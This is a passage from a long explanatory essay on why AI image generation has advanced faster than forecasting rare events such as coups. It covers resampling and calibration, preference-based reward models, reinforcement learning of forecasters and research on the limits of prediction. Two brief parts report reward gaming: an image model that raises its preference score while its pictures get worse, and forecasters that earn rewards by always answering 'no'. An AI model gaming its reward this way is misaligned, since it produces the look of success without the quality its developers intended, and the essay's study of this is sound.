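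Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency brought roughly the same gain. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, so steady improvement required exponentially more data. Common concepts may have scored higher because their training pictures closely resembled the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on a set of 200 million pictures after the 50 million most similar to the test pictures had been removed. The model's scores were lower but still followed the same pattern.

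More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. The researchers picked 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Three image generators also failed on many of these concepts, such as the ocarina, a small wind instrument. The evidence on generators is weaker than the evidence on CLIP because the main measure was an automatic score for how attractive a picture was. Human ratings showed a similar trend, however.

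This correlation can't prove that rarity causes the failures. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) reports an experiment that comes closer. The researchers chose two pairs of concepts that never appeared together in their data and trained an image model on different numbers of pictures of each concept. They then asked it for pictures that combined the concepts in each pair.

| Pair | Pictures of the commoner concept | Pictures of the rarer concept | Success rate |
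|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Each percentage is based on only 25 captions, so 16% and 20% differ by a single success. Balancing the data had a much larger effect. Removing 14,850 pictures of the more common concept, without adding any new ones, raised the success rate for the first pair from 20% to 56%.

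The same researchers also gave rare concepts more weight in training, without deleting anything. On the same 31 million pictures, this raised success from 46% to 63% on one test of unusual combinations and from 44% to 57% on another. Making the model larger helped much less once it had passed 200 million parameters.

Rare subjects are still a problem for more recent generators. *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025) notes that diffusion models draw "a bird" well but often get a Mountain Bluebird wrong. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found larger errors on rare concepts in all four models it examined. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (July 2026) described a model that, when prompted with "A shrimp made of steel", drew something closer to an ordinary shrimp. *RADIANCE*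 (2026) attributes such failures to web data, in which a few patterns are very common and most are rare. These papers mainly discuss open models such as Stable Diffusion 3. The best commercial generators do better on hard prompts, so the problem may be smaller for them.

Image generators can get round the shortage by combining common things. Pictures of steel shrimps are rare, for example, but steel and shrimps each appear in many pictures. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects missing from its training data, and found that the frequency of the separate objects predicted how well it did. Some recent methods rely on the same idea. *ADAPT* (2026) describes one called R2F, in which a language model rewrites a rare request as a more common one and the generator uses the common version to guide its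 drawing. R2F's results vary a lot because the language model's suggestions do.

A forecaster can also learn from common cases, since mutinies, food riots and failed plots are more frequent than successful coups. But knowing about each of these separately doesn't reveal whether a mutiny during a food riot makes the chance of a coup 4% or 15%. Estimating that chance requires either past coups to count or a good theory.

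### Making more examples from the same events

Since balancing the data helped so much with pianos and submarines, it is natural to try it on coups. Analysts have done this with rare events for decades. They duplicate the events (oversampling) or discard nonevents (undersampling), often until each makes up half the training set. The best-known variant is SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which invents new events between existing ones:

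x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two similar events and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one coup took place with inflation at 20% and another at 40%, SMOTE might generate an artificial third at 27%. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works had cited the method by November 2026.

None of these methods adds a real event, and Wang showed that duplication can make estimates less precise. If each event appears twice on average, with the exact number of copies left to chance, the variance of the estimates rises by 25% because some events count for more than others. SMOTE's invented points lie between known events, and theoretical work reviewed by Intharah and colleagues shows that these points become sparser towards the edge of the range where events occur. SMOTE therefore helps little in predicting a coup in conditions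 more extreme than any on record.

Balancing also distorts the probabilities. Suppose the analyst who correctly gave some countries a 20% chance of a coup and the rest 1.25% now trains a model on data in which duplication has raised the share of coups from 5% to 50%. The odds of a coup in the training data are 19 times too high, so the model will turn the 20% into 83% and the 1.25% into 19%. Like the alarmist, it still ranks the countries correctly but is badly calibrated.

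This is why balancing suits image generation better than forecasting. Someone who asks for a picture of a piano in a submarine doesn't want to know how unusual that is, so it does no harm if the model no longer reflects it. A forecaster does need the model to reflect how unusual an event is, because that is part of the answer.

Tests on real data mostly support this. Andersen and colleagues trained models on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing. They measured discrimination by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the event than to one who does not. Balancing lowered ROC-AUC slightly, by 0.002 to 0.01 depending on the method, and worsened the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, the historian who gave all 100 countries a 5% chance of a coup had a total Brier score of 0.0475.

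Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is less pessimistic about SMOTE. On five public datasets, it increased the average calibration error by only 0.009, and its gains in discrimination usually outweighed that increase. Undersampling did much more harm. On a dataset with 70 nonevents for every event, it increased the error from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because so few records remained. Wang's results help explain this, since discarding nonevents is safe only if plenty are left and the analyst corrects the probabilities afterwards. Liu also found that recalibrating the finished model removed most of the damage, though Intharah and colleagues cite other studies that found cases where it did not.

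These methods are well regarded partly because of how their inventors test them. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 studies, none of which measured calibration. Of the 69 that proposed a method, 68 ranked their own first. Oversampling does help weaker models catch more events, but in the survey's own tests SMOTE did not improve the ROC-AUC of strong models. Analysts who want to catch more events can instead lower the probability at which they raise the alarm, which leaves the forecasts unchanged.

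Researchers have used diffusion models to generate synthetic examples of rare events in tabular data. In a comparison of ten strategies, some of which used diffusion, on 13 datasets, leaving the data unchanged worked about as well in most cases. A diffusion model trained on only 100 coups has the same shortage of examples as any other model.

### Synthetic data from outside the archive

Synthetic data can help when it brings in knowledge from outside the dataset. For example, TabPFN's developers trained the model on millions of artificial tables before using it on real ones. It learned how a table's columns tend to relate to an outcome, so it can make good use of a small dataset. In Intharah and colleagues' tests, it ranked cases better than two standard methods, random forests and gradient boosting, but adding SMOTE made it worse.

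A simulator can generate the rare event itself, as often as needed. But a model trained on simulated events learns how often they happen in the simulation. Suppose a recession triples the risk of a coup, but the simulator's designers assumed it only doubles the risk. A model trained on a million simulated years will learn the wrong figure with a tiny standard error, and simulating more years will shrink the standard error without correcting the figure. In weather forecasting, designers can build on well-tested laws of physics. Nobody has laws like that for coups, so the designers would have to estimate the effect of a recession from the same real coups that were too few to train a model without a simulator.

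## The view that feedback makes the difference

According to the feedback view, image generation has advanced faster than the prediction of rare events because AI improves most on tasks where developers can judge attempts quickly, cheaply and often. A developer can have an image generator draw the same prompt 24 times, score the results within minutes and adjust the model to favour the better ones. Developers training a model to forecast coups in Chad can't repeat 2027 to give it more practice.

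This view overlaps with the data view, because a resolved forecasting question provides both an example to learn from and feedback on a forecast. The two views differ on ordinary forecasting questions. Betting sites have resolved hundreds of thousands of these, so examples are plentiful, but the feedback on each forecast still comes late and depends partly on luck.

### Verifier's law

In his 2025 blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every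 task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. Pictures and coup forecasts meet different ones.

| Condition | A picture made from a prompt | A forecast of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Partly: they agree on whether there is a horse, less on which picture looks better | They agree on whether a coup happened, but not on what its probability was |
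| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No, it can take a year |
| It is possible to check many answers at once | Yes | Yes, but each country gives only one outcome a year |
| The check closely tracks quality | Fairly well | Poorly, because of luck |
| It is easy to rank answers from better to worse | Yes | Only after many outcomes |

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can make many small adjustments, each based on a strong signal. As evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that is slow or noisy to check would struggle to become popular. Since hardly any popular benchmarks test tasks that are hard to check, they can't show that AI makes slower progress on such tasks. The word "proportional" also suggests a measured relationship, but Wei does not measure one.

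Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025. He wrote that traditional software automates what programmers can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. A model can practise a task if its environment is resettable (it can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). Image generation meets all three conditions. Predicting rare events in a country does not meet the first, because nobody can return the country to an earlier state and try again. Where a model can't practise, it has to acquire the skill through imitation or through what Karpathy called the "neural net magic of generalization".

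Karpathy's list of tasks that lag behind includes strategic tasks and those that need real-world knowledge, which fits coup forecasting. It also includes creative tasks, which makes the idea harder to use as an explanation for progress in images. To train image generators on feedback, developers first had to find a way to score pictures automatically.

### How people's preferences train an image generator

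*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual solution. People see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose one. Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to give every picture a score, r, such that the scores predict people's choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. When two pictures have equal scores, it predicts an even split. When A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73% of people will choose A. People only have to pick the better of two pictures, without rating either one.

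The reward model can then judge new pictures without any people. Developers can use it to pick the best of several pictures, or to train the generator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adapted a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, to image generators. In outline, the computer repeats these steps:

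1. Generate a group of different pictures from one prompt.
2. Score each picture.
3. Compare each score with the group's average.
4. Adjust the generator to make the above-average pictures more likely and the others less likely.

*Flow-GRPO* describes a training method for flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the finished picture. The method adds randomness along the path because training is much less efficient when the model produces too little variety.

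Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a large experiment of this kind in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They work for Arena, which runs a preference arena, and they trained a reward model on about 5 million votes that visitors cast between April 2025 and June 2026, or roughly 12,000 a day. They then used it with other rewards to tune the image model FLUX.2-dev. Each training step produced 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, so the generator received feedback on 1,152 pictures before the next step.

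In blind comparisons by Arena's visitors, the tuning raised FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating from 1,132.8 to 1,202.1. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 69 points means winning about 60% of head-to-head comparisons. The training prompts came from Arena's own users, which probably helped. The team trained with only one random seed.

More votes produced better generators, with diminishing returns. As judged by a language model, the tuned generator beat the original in 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 votes, and 64.2% with all of them. *HPSv3++* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the quality of the feedback matters. It compares two copies of Qwen-Image whose training differed only in the reward model. Twelve people judged pictures from 100 prompts and preferred those from the copy trained with the newer reward model 77.5% of the time.

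Developers can also get feedback from a program that checks facts about a picture. When *Flow-GRPO* rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for images that passed GenEval's object-detector checks, the model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. The same checker determined both the reward and the test score, so the increase may overstate the improvement.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the tuned and untuned models on 398 new prompts, with people checking pictures for every prompt. About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. On these, a single picture from the tuned model was right 92% of the time, while a person looking through eight pictures from the untuned model found a correct one for 52% of the prompts. On the remaining prompts, looking through three pictures from the untuned model worked about as well as taking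 one from the tuned model.

Much of the tuning therefore made the generator do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that the tuned model solved within 128 attempts and the untuned model did not, but the untuned model solved half of them when given 1,024 attempts. Most of the ability came from earlier training on captioned pictures, which supports the data view. Supporters of the feedback view can reply that this earlier training also has instant feedback, because the program has an exact record of the noise it added to each picture.

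### Judging pictures without a right answer

One objection is that image generation should be hard to train by Wei's first condition, because picture quality can't be proven. No tool can establish that one picture of an astronaut on a horse is better than another, the way a proof checker can establish that a theorem is true.

Supporters of this view reply that training needs only a judgment that is easy to obtain and right more often than chance. If 60% of people prefer one of two pictures, about 100 votes are enough to put the result two standard errors from an even split, even if some voters are careless. Karpathy (2026) says in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests that a council of language models could judge even writing reasonably well.

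Judgments that are easy to obtain can also mislead. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on the preference score alone, the score kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse. The generator added generic decoration and sometimes did not follow the prompt. Even the best version beat the original in only 50.7% of comparisons, again as judged by a language model. Training only on a checklist of each prompt's requirements did worse, at 36.6%. Combining the two, with a penalty for unwanted additions when a prompt required strict adherence, raised the figure to 64.2%.

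Ban and colleagues examined 205 of the combined version's failures and found that it tended to add garbled lettering and to make photorealistic pictures when the prompt had asked for a storybook illustration. They built detectors for both problems. Training with these detectors did not raise the success rate by itself, but averaging the models trained with and without them brought it to 66.0%.

Judgments that took little effort were enough for image generation because people could look at the pictures, see what had gone wrong and change the reward. If a forecasting model learned to double its estimate of every small risk, nobody could spot the mistake by reading its forecasts.

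### How little one outcome reveals

Suppose a country has a 1% chance of a coup this year and a forecaster says 2%. If there is no coup, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0004, slightly worse than the 0.0001 for a forecast of 1%. If there is a coup, which is the outcome that stands out in the record, the exaggerated forecast scores 0.9604, better than the 0.9801 for the correct one.

It is possible to work out how many outcomes it takes for the luck to average out. Call the true probability q, the forecast f and the outcome o, which is 1 for a coup and 0 for none. On a single question, the forecast's Brier score exceeds that of the true probability by:

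(f − o)² − (q − o)² = (f − q)(f + q − 2o)

The average of this difference is (f − q)², and its standard deviation is 2|f − q|√(q(1 − q)). Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is that standard deviation divided by √n. Setting the average difference equal to two standard errors and solving for n gives:

n = 16q(1 − q) / (f − q)²

| True probability | Forecast | Questions needed | Expected events among them |
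|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 400 | 200 |
| 10% | 20% | 144 | 14 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,600 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 16,000 | 16 |

It takes about 16 occurrences of a rare event, no matter how rare, to show that a forecast is twice the true probability. If 100 countries each have a 1% annual risk of a coup, 16 coups would take about 16 years. At an annual risk of 0.1%, they would take about 160 years. Coups also tend to have shared causes, so the outcomes are not fully independent and the wait would be longer.

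A model in training can adjust slightly after each outcome instead of waiting for a difference of two standard errors. But luck takes just as many outcomes to average out, and many of the adjustments will be in the wrong direction. Pooling different subjects helps more. If a model overstates small risks of every kind, 16 events drawn from coups, bank failures and product recalls could be enough to detect the bias, though not to show which countries are most likely to have a coup.

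### Training language models on resolved questions

Researchers have nevertheless begun to train forecasters by reinforcement learning. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that it is time to do this on a large scale, but they identify three obstacles. One is that outcomes are noisy and similar events are sparse. Another is that backtesting, which avoids the wait for outcomes, works only for events after the date at which a model's knowledge ends. The supply of usable questions therefore shrinks whenever developers move to a newer model, whereas captioned pictures remain usable.

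The last obstacle is that a model can earn rewards without reasoning well. A guess on a yes-or-no question is often right, and for a rare event "no" is nearly always right. Lee and colleagues propose using past events that the model recalls poorly, inventing alternative versions of real events, and giving extra rewards for answering subquestions.

In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how much luck interferes with training. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. One copy of a small language model, Qwen 2.5, learned from the correct answers. Another learned from simulated outcomes, so a problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of being labelled 100 and was otherwise labelled 0. For comparison, a third copy was rewarded only for putting its answer in the right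 format.

After training, the copy that saw the correct answers got about 75% of problems right, and the one rewarded for format got about 67.5%. The copy that learned from outcomes averaged about 65% over repeated runs. In most runs, noisy feedback was therefore worse than no feedback on the answers. This is less surprising given that, by the formula, it takes 400 outcomes to show that a 60% forecast is wrong when the true chance is 50%, and Levy trained on only 512 examples.

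Levy also tried real outcomes, using resolved questions from two forecasting sites, but the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy then replaced the outcomes with current prices from the 512 busiest yes-or-no markets on Polymarket. A price of 30 cents immediately gives the model a target of 30%, which avoids both the wait for an outcome and the randomness of a single result. The scores below are log scores against the market price, so lower is better.

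| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 | not trained |

These are large gains from a poor starting point. A forecaster that answered 50% every time would score 0.693. All three Qwen models began with worse scores than that, and Claude's was only slightly better. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to avoid confident errors. When Levy gave the models longer summaries of the news, Claude improved more than the trained models did.

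Levy did not score rare events separately, so the average could easily hide a lack of progress on them. Market prices are also inherently limited as training targets, since a model trained to match them learns the market's mistakes too.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that a feature of GRPO weakens the evidence against training on outcomes. The standard version divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which gives every question about the same influence. When a model correctly forecasts a 1% chance of an event, the feedback pushes the forecast down in the 99 cases out of 100 where the event doesn't happen, and up in the one where it does. Under the Brier score alone, the upward push is 99 times as strong, so the pushes cancel out. The division makes each push equally strong, so the more frequent downward pushes drive the forecast towards zero. This is a serious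 flaw for rare events, though it doesn't obviously explain why Levy's models settled on 50%.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, left out the division and used about a hundred times as many questions. They began with roughly 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, and another discarded bad ones and removed hints about the answers, which left 52,183 questions. When the hints were not removed, training made the forecasts worse.

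Their questions are open-ended, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A model can't get that right half the time by guessing, as it could with a yes-or-no question, so a correct answer is better evidence of good reasoning. The model gives a name and a probability, s, that it is right. Part of the model's reward is an adapted Brier score, which is 1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one.

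If an answer has a true probability q of being right and the model states a probability s, its expected reward is 2qs − s². This is highest, at q², when the model states the true probability. The maximum is 0.0004 for an answer with a 2% chance of being right and 0.0025 for one with a 5% chance, so the model gains almost nothing from finding the likelier of two unlikely answers. This fits Chandak and colleagues' finding that the Brier reward alone discouraged exploration on hard questions. Rewarding only correct answers damaged calibration, so they combined the two rewards.

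OpenForecaster8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, matched much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025. Training on real outcomes had improved its accuracy, calibration and consistency. A model can therefore learn to forecast ordinary events from their results, at least when there are tens of thousands of outcomes and the answers are hard to guess.

The evidence does not extend to rare events. The headline results combine all the questions, and the researchers' method of making questions leaves out much of what a coup forecaster needs. A question about who will become prime minister assumes that someone will. Questions written from the news also cover few of the quiet years that would teach a model how uncommon coups are. Chandak and colleagues hope that open-ended questions will help models anticipate shocks that nobody has thought to list. That would be valuable, but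 distinguishing a 1% risk from a 2% risk is a different skill.

### Where laboratories put their effort

Karpathy has also given a commercial reason for uneven progress. In the 2026 talk, he attributed it both to whether tasks are verifiable and to whether laboratories care about them, since companies build more training environments where there is more money to be made. As an example of deliberate effort, he said that the models' chess improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after someone at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess data. Willison (2026) quotes an April post in which Karpathy says that coding has advanced partly because tests give a clear reward and partly because businesses value it, so the largest share of the team works on it.

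The investment explanation could also apply to image generation and coup forecasting, though Karpathy was not discussing them. The forecasting experiments have been small. Levy could run any of the thesis experiments in under 12 hours on four processors, and Chandak and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters. These experiments provide little evidence of what a leading laboratory could achieve if it made forecasting a priority.

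Insurers, banks and governments would all pay for better estimates of disaster risk, however, so lack of demand is not a convincing reason for the neglect of rare-event prediction. A more plausible reason is that investment follows feedback, since a team can show its managers better pictures within a month but may need years to show them better coup forecasts. More money would buy more forecasting questions written from the news, as well as simulations that produce outcomes in seconds, but it would not shorten the wait for the next 16 coups.

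## The view that some events cannot be predicted

Narayanan, Kapoor and the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik would expect many forecasts of coups to be poor even if developers had records of thousands of coups and learned the result of every forecast within seconds. They think much of the difficulty lies in the events themselves, so better models will not remove it. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as writing that predictive AI "will likely never work, because of the inherent difficulties in predicting human behavior".

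In *Limits to prediction*, the introductory reading for a Princeton course, Salganik and Narayanan (2024) assume that computers and algorithms will not be the constraint on prediction, because betting against the ingenuity of machine-learning researchers seems unwise. They also set aside whether the universe is deterministic. They focus on what a forecaster can find out before an event and how well past cases predict future ones. They see no significant limit on telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, because each picture contains all the information needed for the answer.

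### The Fragile Families Challenge

Much of their evidence comes from the competition to predict children's lives that Narayanan described in the 2019 talk. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the full results. The data covered 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Each family's data included 12,942 variables, drawn from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine.

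The organisers gave participants the outcomes at age 15 for half the families and withheld the other half for testing. The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had done job training. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

The organisers scored them with a measure called R²:

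R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and predictions no better than the average have an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives figures of 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. Even an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89.

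The four-variable formula nearly matched the best entries and beat many of the teams. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

With so many teams and methods, one group's incompetence can't explain the result. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely improved accuracy. That suggests the teams had found most of what their methods could extract from the data. But they all trained their models on the same 2,121 families, so they shared any problem that came from having too few examples.

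### Where the error comes from

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything recorded in the data about a person, and f(X) is the model's prediction. The first part, irreducible error, measures how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. The second, learning error, measures how far the prediction is from the average outcome for those people.

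If half the children with identical records have a grade average of 2 and half have a 4, the best single prediction is 3. It is off by 1 every time, so the irreducible squared error is 1. A model that predicts 3.5 adds a learning error of 0.25. Training it on more children could remove the learning error but not the irreducible error.

The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out why children with similar records had such different grades. They deliberately included many children for whom the competition's best algorithm had been badly wrong.

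| Child | Predicted grade average | Actual | What the data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | That term he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and relatives gave her a great deal of help |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, but the lowest answer on the survey was "not very close" |

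Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Nobody could have recorded this, or Charles's term in the basement, when the predictors were collected at age nine. But a survey could have asked about Lola's neighbour or offered Hennessey a stronger answer. Lundberg and colleagues count all four cases as irreducible error because they define that error relative to the facts in the dataset. Only Bella's and Charles's cases clearly support the claim that the events themselves, and not just the questionnaire, limit prediction.

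The interviews cannot show how much of the total error comes from each source. Explanations are also easy to find in hindsight. A parent's death may seem to explain why a child's grades fell, even though other children lose a parent and keep up their grades.

Collecting more facts about each person would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model would need either vastly more cases or good theory about which facts matter. Salganik and Narayanan call this the "8 billion problem", because there are only so many people to learn from.

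Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling an outcome unpredictable on such evidence. They count only pure chance as a true limit, and attribute the rest of the error to imperfect models, poor measurement of the outcome, and missing or badly measured facts. They argue that nobody can know the limit because nobody can tell how much of the error comes from these other sources. This is a good objection to claiming that an outcome can never be predicted, but it gives no reason to expect large gains. Salganik and Narayanan acknowledge that they had hoped to quantify irreducible error in an earlier version of their course and did not succeed.

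### Two larger tests from 2026

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested 484 life outcomes from the Fragile Families study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. These findings make it less likely that the earlier Fragile Families result was poor only because the organisers happened to choose six difficult outcomes.

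Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with R² reaching 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But a model with one variable usually did almost as well as the elaborate ones, with a median difference in R² of 0.01. For height, the child's sex and height at age nine were enough to match the best model.

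These results make it unlikely that the original six outcomes were unusual. They are weaker evidence about current AI, because Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and did not try newer ones such as TabPFN, the model that learns from artificial tables.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, including Kapoor and Salganik, 2026) addresses the shortage of cases. In a 2024 competition, 147 participants tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a survey, and others used government registers covering the whole population.

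The researchers scored entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of people who had a child | 22% | 15% |
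| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The small survey did better largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children. Predictions from that question alone had an F1 of 0.64. A high F1 is also easier to get when the outcome is common, but the survey model still scored 0.63 after the researchers matched the two birth rates. Training on more than about 100,000 people from the registers brought little improvement. A language model adapted to the task scored 0.57, slightly below a more conventional method.

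The ceiling comes from a simulation that gave the model everyone's age, partnership status and intentions. The simulated outcomes still depended on chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception, so even this model failed to predict some births. The best survey model fell 0.24 short of a perfect score, and chance in these three processes accounts for roughly 0.06 to 0.14 of that gap. The rest could come from missing information, imperfect methods or chance in other events, such as meeting a partner.

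There is good evidence that chance limits how well births can be predicted, and that forecasters have not reached that limit. A shortage of cases was not the main problem, contrary to what the data view would suggest, and one well-chosen question improved predictions more than millions of records did.

### How events become unpredictable

Weather is the standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences in starting conditions grow until they change the outcome. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, it grows tenfold in about 6.6 days, so measuring today's atmosphere ten times as accurately would extend the useful forecast by less than a week. Better measurement would keep extending the forecast, but each additional week would require roughly another tenfold improvement.

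Sometimes the decisive information exists but the forecaster can't get it. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba. CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Soviet planners knew about the missiles, just as the plotters of a coup know things that an outside forecaster doesn't. The same event can therefore be fairly predictable to one person and almost unpredictable to another.

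Imitation can turn small accidents into large differences. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any other result was possible. A song's success varied more between worlds when the page ranked songs by popularity.

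All eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, so knowing more about either could not have made the differences predictable. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) simulated how posts spread on a network like Twitter and found that even slight uncertainty about a post's quality greatly reduced how well anyone could predict its reach. Protests may grow in a similar way if people are more willing to join a large crowd, though neither study tested that.

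Finally, people react to forecasts. If a bank decides that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts, as when a government learns that a coup is likely and arrests the plotters. Brenner contrasts this with the weather, since carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain. However, these reactions mainly limit forecasts that reach the people involved, and would not prevent someone from making an accurate forecast and keeping it secret.

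All four mechanisms give good reason to expect a limit to how well anyone can predict coups, but they don't show where that limit is or whether today's forecasters are near it.

### Is there room above the best human forecasters?

In "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They argued that forecasts of such events have high irreducible error and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

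The second half of that reason matters more. Even when an event is very hard to predict, AI could still do much better than people if people overlook much of the little that can be known. The life-outcome competitions can't show whether people do, because they compared statistical models with each other and not with trained forecasters.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that one system matched the best humans on ForecastBench, but that does not refute the prediction either. The test is whether AI goes on to pull well ahead of them. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), puts the odds that it will at about 70 to 30.

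Alexander was replying to Daniel Reeves, who coauthored a 2010 study comparing prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' errors were only 3% smaller for sports and 6% smaller for film takings, which may mean that little more was left to predict. Alexander answered that sports leagues deliberately try to keep contests uncertain, for instance by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets improved on a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 in Brier score. Professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus, where many questions concern geopolitics, improved on the same constant forecast by 0.13.

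That shows that geopolitical questions are easier than football games, but it does not show that top forecasters have much left to learn. Always forecasting 50% is also a very weak baseline when a test includes unlikely events. Someone who knows only that an event has a base rate of 1%, and forecasts 1%, improves on that baseline by 0.24.

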